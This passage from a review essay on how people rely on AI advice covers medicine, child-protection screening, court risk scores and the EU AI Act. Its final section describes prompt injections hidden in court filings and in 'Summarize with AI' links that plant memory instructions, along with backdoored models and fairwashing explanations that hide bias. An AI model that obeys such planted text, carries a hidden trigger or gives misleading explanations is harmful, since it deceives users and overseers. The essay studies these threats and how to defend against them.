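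Much of the difference between the two tasks is probably explained by how easily a person can check the highlighted spot. A factory worker had a picture of a faultless product on the screen. If the heat map highlighted a component, she could compare the two pictures to see whether the component was missing. The whole decision took about five seconds. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare with a highlighted shadow.

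The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had an even harder task. They had to weigh the X-ray against symptoms and laboratory results, and the biased model's mistake was in how it reached its conclusion, not in something missing from a picture. To catch it, a clinician had to treat the heat map as evidence about the model, while the factory workers only had to use it as a hint about where to look.

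For that reason, the heat maps in the factory may have helped more by showing workers where to look than by explaining the AI's score. Senoner and colleagues stress that the heat map adds no information from the AI's side, because the score is the same. But it gives the worker a location, which a score of 12 out of 100 does not. A box around the suspected defect might have worked as well, even if it revealed nothing about how the AI had reached its score. An experiment with a third group that saw such boxes could settle this.

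Written explanations can help experts too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), radiologists diagnosed cases most accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, and less accurately when it gave only a diagnosis or a list of alternatives. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' law school experiment, where students could also check the argument against material in front of them. In the study of rare blood diseases, by contrast, seeing the model's reasoning did not help physicians after a biased response. They had seen the model's answer before they read the reasoning, and may have been reluctant to reconsider it a second time.

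### Agreement and influence

A doctor may often agree with an AI without having learned anything from it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much the AI's output changes a doctor's mind, and whether the change is for the better. They analysed four medical studies, on MRI scans, heart recordings, X-rays and endoscopy, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions in total. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence on the quality of those decisions varied widely.

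One of their measures, self-anchoring bias, compares how often a doctor keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right with how often she switches to the right one. It divides the odds of the first by the odds of the second, both calculated over all cases. Ana, the radiologist with 100 mammograms, kept a wrong answer 9 times and switched to a right one 15 times. Her odds are 9/91 and 15/85, so her self-anchoring bias is about 0.56. In the MRI study the figure was 6.94, which means the clinicians' odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice were about seven times their odds of switching to the right one.

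RAIR contains almost the same information, since it also compares these two outcomes. The framework adds more when the doctor and the AI agree. Campagner and colleagues count a change in confidence as influence, so a doctor who was right and becomes more confident has benefited even though her answer stays the same. RAIR and RSR leave such cases out. They can matter in a clinic, where a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis may skip a biopsy she would otherwise have ordered.

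The X-ray study had the highest overall influence index, at 0.27. The studies also used different systems, cases and clinicians, so this result doesn't show that AI advice works better for X-rays than for MRI scans in general. Clinicians may also change their answers partly because they look at the image again. Researchers could measure this effect with a group that answers twice without seeing any advice.

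Campagner and colleagues want designers to use such measurements to adapt the system to its users, for example where specialists ignore advice that would have corrected them and trainees accept any advice they see. So far, the framework only describes these differences. Experiments would still have to show that adapting the display to them improves decisions.

### When the AI is far more accurate than the doctor

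In most of these experiments the AI was somewhat better or somewhat worse than the experts. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the gap was much wider. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps, as doctors do. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a coordinating program that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

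Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI with generalist physicians on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or the physician started with a short summary and received further findings only on request. The paper reports that the AI diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

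To estimate how much a doctor could add to such a system, suppose that she and the AI both diagnose 100 of the very hard cases, and that her chance of being right is 36% whether or not the AI is right. The AI gets 17 cases wrong, and she gets about 6 of those right. In about 53 others, the AI is right and she is wrong. If she could always tell which of them was right, the two together would score 89. But if she corrects the AI in only three of those six cases and wrongly overrules it in more than three of the 53, they will do worse than the AI alone. This calculation probably overstates what she could add, since cases that the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for her too.

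By Raees and Papangelis's definition, a doctor who accepts every diagnosis from this system is complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. Yet on these cases she would do better than a colleague who exercised independent judgement fairly well. The definition describes a real skill, but when the AI is this much better, the skill adds at most a few points, and using it badly loses many more. Asking doctors to be more sceptical in general would probably make their diagnoses worse.

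The sum leaves out the physician's ability to check the AI's diagnosis. Her 36% measures how often she can find the diagnosis herself. Once the AI has named a disease, she may be able to check for it even if she would not have thought of it, for instance by ordering an antibody test that is positive in nearly all patients who have it. Appropriate reliance would then mean knowing which diagnoses to confirm before treatment and which to act on at once, given how dangerous the treatment is and how accurate the AI is. She may also know something that nobody told the AI, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine, and overruling the AI for that reason is different from overruling it because its answer seems unlikely.

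A doctor using a system like MAI-DxO has to decide whether to accept its final diagnosis, and also whether to ask each question and order each test it proposes. A test that finds nothing may still have been worth ordering, so measures such as RAIR, which need a right answer for every decision, don't apply to these steps.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. Citing the technology site TechCrunch, 박 (2026) notes in the Korean article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that hospitals usually give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, while the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners. The gap between the AI and the people who would normally handle such cases may be considerably smaller.

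### From simulated cases to practice

A simulated case is a written record whose facts someone has already selected, whereas a patient in a clinic may forget a symptom or mention it only on the way out. Another recent study came closer to practice by testing an OpenAI model on emergency-room diagnoses. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while clinicians must also consider images, sounds and how the patient behaves. A doctor may therefore disagree with the model's advice for good reasons that a text-based experiment would never reveal.

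Wrong advice is also much more common in experiments than it should be in practice, because errors that occur once in a hundred cases would take too long to study. In the mammography study, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 later images. Based on the published rates, inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62% of those 40 right. With two wrong suggestions instead of 12, the same rates would give about 77%. But the rates would probably change, because radiologists who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for mistakes and then catch a smaller share of them. The experiment therefore can't show how often such software would mislead radiologists in a hospital.

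*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) used a more realistic setting than most earlier trials, which had relied on written cases. An AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. The researchers still found a sign of overreliance. A suggestion in the middle of a consultation can affect what the doctor asks next, and so what evidence she sees. The two-step procedure cannot capture this effect, because the doctor receives advice only after she has reached a first answer.

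Evidence from real clinics is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted patients' consultations with specialists. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors with PreA from those of doctors without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the notes differ, and the researchers call these results compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt its content directly.

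That may be too strong. If the chatbot mostly wrote what a specialist would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had copied them. The trial included no planted errors, for ethical reasons, so it provides little evidence about what doctors would do with a bad assessment. Still, it suggests that the large effects in simulations, where wrong advice is frequent and doctors have no real patient in front of them, may not appear in ordinary consultations.

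Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to 박. Final diagnoses alone would show whether patients do better with the system. To learn whether doctors can tell when to rely on its advice, the researchers would also need to record what the doctors thought before seeing the advice.

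## Decision systems in use in courts, child protection and medicine

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once showed social workers false risk scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically do on purpose. Researchers who study systems in use can learn from such accidents. They can also observe influences that a one-hour experiment leaves out, such as the fear of a mistake that reaches the newspapers, habits that form over months, and rules that require a supervisor's approval to disagree with the software.

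The main weakness of studies of these systems is that the right answer is often unknown. For example, a court can learn whether someone returns for trial only if the judge releases them after the arrest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. People at work also rarely record a first judgement made without the AI, so researchers can seldom calculate RAIR or RSR.

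### Wrong risk scores in child protection

Since August 2016, staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate reports of suspected neglect or abuse. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. In its first version, one model predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care and another whether someone would report the child again, and staff saw the higher of the two scores. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

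*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from faulty data. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and with what staff had done.

Staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled as mandatory to investigate, but 57% of those it labelled by mistake.

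The same pattern would appear if staff had ignored the tool, so the researchers also compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Staff still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that correctly belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58%. However, they investigated about the same share of this group whatever score they saw, which is odd if the displayed scores caused the increase. The evidence that staff used other information is therefore stronger than the evidence that the tool improved their decisions.

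A correct score also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly checked the staff's decisions by looking at what investigators found. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the staff's choices, but only for the investigated families.

It probably helped that staff could still open the records that the tool had misread, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. People hired later may not have the same habits. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. The researchers suggest that displaying its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from checking the original records. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation, which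 makes the second possibility a real concern.

### Staff, the tool and racial disparities

Another team compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and reported that staff had reduced racial disparities. The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their analysis. The table shows the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last row shows results for a stricter rule, calculated from their data.

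| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high-risk reports | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The size of the gap under the tool alone depends on the threshold. Investigating every high-risk report would cover 58% of children, considerably more than staff investigated. But even with the stricter threshold, the tool alone would produce a wider gap than staff did, so the finding that staff narrowed it looks sound.

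Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their conclusion that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it after new data changed the result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. They had scored decisions by whether children later entered foster care. An investigation can lead to foster care, so the decision to investigate can affect the outcome used to judge it.

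The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) credits the tool with reducing disparities. It cites a before-and-after study, with unaffected reports as a comparison, in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. This is compatible with the other finding, because the study cited by the county compares staff who have the tool with staff who don't, while the other study compares them with the tool alone. Staff with the tool could do better than both. However, the table shows very little change in the overall gap, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change either. The county is also evaluating its own programme.

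### What has happened to the tool since

The county has dropped the prediction of further reports, since a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. It has also given the remaining prediction more influence. Under the rules the Department of Human Services described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 sets the default to "investigate" if a child under 16 lives in the household. A score of 1 to 12 sets it to "do not investigate" if all the children are at least seven. In both cases, staff see a label instead of the number. Supervisors can change the default and regularly do. But if a fault like the one in 2016 lowered a ten-year-old's score from 19 to 12, it would now also switch the default from "investigate" to "do not investigate".

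ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports complaints that the tool discriminates against parents with disabilities. A lawyer for several families said that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation in February 2023, but the department declined to comment. Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use.

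### A tool that helped without being followed

The strongest evidence that such a tool can protect children comes from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) studied 4,681 reports, which teams of about five social workers discussed before deciding whether to investigate. For a random selection of reports, the team could consult a risk score. They measured harm with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a child's family, so the trial largely avoids the selective labels problem.

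Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated the same share of reports as before, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They moved investigations towards children more likely to come to harm, but not simply by following the score.

Grimon and Mills found a possible explanation in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, they appear to have paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. The score may have summarised the family's history and left teams more time for the current allegation. The score also predicts how much risk a child faces, whereas the team has to decide whether a visit would reduce that risk. A family already well known to the agency might have a high score but gain little from another visit.

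A study that measured only how often decisions matched the score would have found little effect and missed the benefit. The trial also reported synergy, since teams with the tool appeared to do better than the tool would have done alone. This comparison relied on a simulation because the law did not allow the agency to leave decisions to the software.

Staff in another Colorado county, Douglas, also rarely changed their decisions to match a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) analyses transcripts of their discussions. The staff ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on the past and left out the context. They did not object in principle to using an algorithm. The transcripts show how staff justified disagreeing with a score,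 but not whether they were right to disagree.

### Judges with goals of their own

Courts in Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison. These defendants are nearly identical, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

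Judges were influenced by the scores but often departed from them. Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to prison received one. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, while the overall rate of imprisonment stayed the same. If this had put the more dangerous people in prison, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The version Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

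Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but still see him as less to blame and spare him prison. That is a disagreement about the purpose of the sentence, and it would be wrong to count it as underreliance.

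Some departures from the scores are harder to justify. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Judges also have to think about their careers. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may protect judges from blame if they are lenient. This could explain why sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average after courts began using the scores, even though the scores could be used only to recommend longer sentences for them. Perhaps judges felt safer being lenient to those who scored low. This explanation is speculative, but a laboratory experiment could not have revealed the effect because its participants do not face re-election.

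### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, make bail decisions more accurate. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. In each case the judge either demanded cash bail or released the person on a signature. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the recommendation.

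Random assignment avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the judge hears 100 cases without the recommendation and releases 75 people on a signature, of whom 15 commit a crime and 60 do not. In 100 similar cases with the recommendation, the judge releases 72, of whom 12 commit a crime and 60 do not. Nobody knows how many of the people required to post bail would have committed no crime if released without it. But because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature, and the judge released 60 of them each time. Unnecessary demands for bail should therefore be about equally common in both groups. Since three fewer of the people released committed a crime, the recommendation prevented about three errors, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

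In the real trial, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge released people who then missed court or committed crimes, or how often the judge demanded bail unnecessarily. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge had seen it and 69.9% where the judge had not. Following the formula every time would have been worse, mainly because more people would have faced unnecessary demands for bail.

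In the pooled experiments, people who were better than the AI alone usually did better still with its advice, but this judge did not. However, these are interim data, and Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. In the 2025 version, Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider only the choice between bail and release on a signature, although a person who pays bail goes free and a person released on a signature may stay in jail for other reasons.

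The Dane County result fits the wider evidence. In their review of AI in judicial decisions, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most. One reason is that the tools are only moderately good. In a review of six tools used before trial, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so guessing at random would give 0.5. Judges also see things that the tools don't measure. Some are informative, such as a gang tattoo, and some are mostly noise, such as how a defendant carries himself. Researchers know little about when judges overrule a score because of informative cues and when they do so because of noise.

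### Breast screening and the effect of a whole workflow

AI has produced clearer benefits in Sweden's MASAI trial, although not necessarily because radiologists judged its advice well. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI than with ordinary double reading, within the margin set for the trial. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, which goes too far because the published rates amount to about 82 women with such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

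The evidence that screening with AI found more cancers is stronger. In earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), it detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to epocrates, specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 73.8% with double reading and significantly higher with AI. The published rates imply that it was about 80% with AI. But roughly two thirds of that improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening and would have appeared even if the number of cancers diagnosed later had not fallen. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm.

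These effects come from the whole workflow, in which the software both set the number of readers and marked the images. Most of the saving in work came from sending images to one reader instead of two, and that part would have been just as large if radiologists had ignored every mark. Radiologists might have found the extra cancers by following the marks, or because a high score made them examine the whole image more carefully.

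### Losing skill, and support in routine care

Even when AI advice improves decisions, people may become worse at deciding without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

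This looks like the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators, but the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, which might be easier to reverse. A trial could distinguish these explanations by following doctors for longer and giving some of them regular sessions without AI.

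*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a language model system, AI Consult, in ordinary care, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The system checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them when it detected a possible error. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

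The clinicians wrote down their own assessment before the system commented on it, which resembles the two-step procedure and should help them keep practising. But the main result again measures the effect of the arrangement as a whole. The doctors who counted the errors worked from written records, so part of the improvement could come from better notes. The study found no significant difference in how patients fared.

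### What EU law expects of the person in charge

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in courts, policing, public services and medical devices. Four of its articles directly concern how people use AI advice.

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 | The supplier must explain how to interpret the output, how accurate the system is and where its limits lie. |
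| 14 | The design must allow a person to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. |
| 15 | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against tampering. |
| 86 | A person seriously affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. |

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as justice, and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to the American systems described above, but they show how realistic its expectations are.

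Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard AI output, and social workers and judges routinely did. Knowing when to disregard it is harder. The Dane County judge overruled about a quarter of the recommendations, and seeing them had no measurable benefit. Article 14 also warns only against relying too much on AI, while the field studies of courts and child protection mostly found people departing from the scores. In those settings, a reminder about automation bias could lead people to use good advice even less.

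Allegheny's staff compensated for many wrong scores, but they do not seem to have discovered that the tool was broken. A screener who sees one score that is too low has no reason to suspect a faulty database query. An agency is more likely to find such a fault by regularly recalculating a sample of scores than by asking staff to be vigilant, so recalculation would better serve the robustness requirement in Article 15.

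The information required by Article 13 is often missing. In interviews cited by the Department of Human Services, Allegheny's screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that very few studies of court tools report calibration, so a judge may be unable to tell whether a predicted risk of 30% matches the actual rate.

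Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. If the Polish results reflect a real loss of skill, a doctor who is competent when the software is introduced may not stay competent, and one-off training would not be enough.

Allegheny County took Andrew and Lauren Hackney's baby daughter into custody in 2021. Their lawyer told ABA Journal that a caseworker had said "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. The county says caseworkers never see the score after the decision to investigate. The American Civil Liberties Union knew of no agency that tells parents their score. If a rule like Article 86 covered such a decision, the parents could at least ask what part the score had played.

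The agency might not be able to answer. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched most recommendations even when the judge had not seen them, so a match in a particular case does not show whether the recommendation affected the decision. The judge or social worker may not know either. An organisation could give a better answer if staff recorded a provisional decision before they saw the score. This takes time, however, and the experiments on anchoring suggest it may make staff less willing to change their minds.

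## Where shared decisions are open to attack and how they are protected

Faulty database queries caused the false risk scores in Allegheny County, but someone with access to the data could have produced the same scores on purpose. Deliberate errors are harder to deal with than accidental ones because an attacker can choose which cases to corrupt and try to avoid alerting the person deciding.

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants and what they can and cannot change. A bank, for example, might use an AI to recommend whether to grant a loan and have a loan officer decide. A language model summarises the applicant's documents, and the officer sees the recommendation and the reasons for it on a screen.

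| Stage | What an attacker could corrupt | What this could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The income or debts on record for one applicant | Wrong advice about that applicant |
| Training data | The past loans from which the model learns | Wrong advice about a whole group of applicants |
| Documents | A letter or statement that the language model reads | A summary that favours the applicant |
| Advice | The model, or the recommendation it sends | Wrong advice despite correct data |
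| Explanation | The reasons that the officer or applicant sees | Biased advice that looks fair |
| Display | What appears on the officer's screen | A decision based on advice the model never gave |

An applicant can usually change only the documents he submits, while a software supplier may be able to change the model. A bank that wants to hide discrimination controls nearly everything, including the explanation. A protection that stops a dishonest applicant may do nothing about a dishonest bank, so one decision can need several threat models.

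Attackers also have different aims. Some want the officer to accept wrong advice, for example to get a loan approved. Others want her to distrust a good system, so that she ignores its warnings about fraud. Still others want private information, such as a customer's income or a copy of the bank's model, and they can get it even if every loan decision is correct.

### When a human check stops an attack

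Most research on attacks concerns AI systems that act alone. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. They found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors, although their partly automated search may have missed some. They argue that researchers should judge an attack by its effect on the person and the AI together, because an attack that fools only the model has not yet changed the decision.

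Studies reviewed in the paper found that people who are confident in their own judgement defer to AI less, and people under time pressure defer more. The findings on task complexity conflict, with some studies reporting more trust on simple tasks, some reporting more on complex ones, and several reporting the least trust in between. The paper also contradicts itself on risk. In one passage, people use AI more when mistakes have serious consequences, but in another they become more cautious about it. The claim that such factors affect reliance is well supported, but a bank could not yet use them to predict whether a particular attack would succeed.

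Fan and colleagues also argue that a person who sees the AI make mistakes may stop following it, so that further attacks achieve nothing. In their simulation of ten decisions in a row, a few attacks did more harm than many. But no people took part, and the simulated person reacted to bad advice immediately. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she never learns whether someone she turned down would have repaid, so her trust in the AI may not fall at all.

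Making people distrust an AI harms their decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are, and the harm grows with the gap. In the simulation, the person was right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. Suppose the officer notices one planted error in ten recommendations and decides the other nine cases herself. She will make about 0.9 mistakes, compared with 1.8 if she had followed the AI, so the attack has improved those nine decisions. If the accuracies were reversed, giving up on the AI would double her mistakes from 0.9 to 1.8.

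The simulation also assumes that an attack never affects the person's own judgement, and a human check depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose an attacker reverses the AI's correct advice on 100 applications. The officer would judge 80 of them correctly from her own evidence, and she keeps a right answer 60% of the time when the AI contradicts her (an RSR of 0.6). She therefore stops the attack in 48 cases and follows the wrong advice in the other 52. If the attacker has altered the applications themselves, so that she would judge only 20 correctly, she stops the attack in just 12 cases with the same RSR.

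If someone had altered the records that Allegheny's staff used to catch false scores, the staff and the tool would probably have made the same mistakes. Fan and colleagues cite research on altered images that deceive both AI systems and people who have little time to look at them.

### Hidden instructions in documents and links

An attacker can also give the AI text that the person doesn't see. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into a document in the hope that a language model will follow them. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff who hid instructions in a court filing, telling any AI that processed it to agree with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. The Connecticut case appears to be the first of its kind in a US court, according to Scottish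 Legal News' *And finally… joke’s on you*. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that strange white spaces in the text gave him away. He responded by hiding more instructions, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

In Brazil, lawyers were fined $16,000 after a court's own AI flagged hidden text in their filing that asked for superficial legal scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. This attempt was caught, so we can't infer much from it about how often such attacks work. A successful attack would be hard to spot, because a judge might think that an AI summary favoured one side but see nothing in the filing to explain why.

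Businesses have tried something similar with AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. They came from 31 companies in industries that included finance, health and legal services. The prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

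In an example Microsoft invented, a finance chief clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button. How well the real prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and some earlier problems no longer occurred when Microsoft tested for them. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure whether they changed anyone's decisions.

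Microsoft advises people to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references may help, but the explanation comes from the system that someone may have tampered with. The assistant could list plausible advantages of the recommended company and leave out the stored instruction that prompted the recommendation. Microsoft also suggests looking through the assistant's saved memories, which is better because the instruction should be there.

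### When an explanation exposes tampering

Explanations are more useful against a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Ordinary accuracy tests usually miss backdoors because the test cases don't contain the trigger. But when the trigger appears, it tends to dominate the output. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how heat maps of a tampered model concentrate on the trigger. If an explanation showed that a loan recommendation depended almost entirely on one odd word in a letter, the officer would have good reason to report it.

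*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a related method on models that handle both images and text. In one test, a detector raised an alarm on all 500 prompts that contained a trigger. The researchers then identified the word that contributed most to each alarm. Removing that word cleared the alarm in 491 cases, so the explanation nearly always identified the cause.

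The detector also raised false alarms on 2.6% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, staff would see about 260 false alarms for every real one and might soon ignore every alarm. Showing them the suspicious word would at least make each alarm quicker to check.

A bank may want to find a backdoor before anyone uses the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that an auditor can often find one without running the suspect model, by examining its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The method often ranks part of the trigger first among tens of thousands of possible word fragments. However, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model that the suspect one was made from, and an attacker who knows about the check can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

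### Explanations that hide a biased model

A bank that discriminates may want to make its model look fair by giving misleading explanations, a practice researchers call fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces the formal study of fairwashing to 2019, when researchers showed that a simple stand-in model could closely match an unfair model's decisions while offering fair-looking explanations. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a discriminatory model could also be built to look fair under LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for identifying which features influenced a decision. Both methods test a model on artificial variations of real cases, so a model that discriminates against real people but treats the artificial cases fairly will look fair in the explanation.

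Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, repeated this attack with data on credit and crime. Their credit model favoured men, and their crime models favoured white people. They then tested whether three checks would score a truthful explanation better than a false one. Two older checks failed in half of their comparisons. The researchers' own check, AXE, succeeded in all ten.

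AXE takes the feature ranked most important in an explanation and finds other real cases with similar values for that feature. It then checks whether the model's decisions in those cases predict its decision in the case being explained. In one test on the credit data, the explanation that named the applicant's sex scored 1.00, while the false explanation scored 0.68.

The test was easier than a real audit because the biased models based their decisions on race or sex alone. Suppose a bank's model decides by income but, for every 100 applicants, also rejects three women it would have accepted if they were men. Income would predict about 97 of the 100 decisions, and sex far fewer. If each explanation were scored on its most important feature alone, the innocent one that names income would score higher than one that names sex, even though the model discriminates. An auditor who sees only the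 false explanation also has to decide whether a score such as 0.68 is suspiciously low.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. Combining them may make deception harder, but both methods still rely on artificial cases.

A bank can also mislead people with an explanation that is true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that refuses a woman a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man, even though its stated policy is to prefer explanations with the fewest changes.

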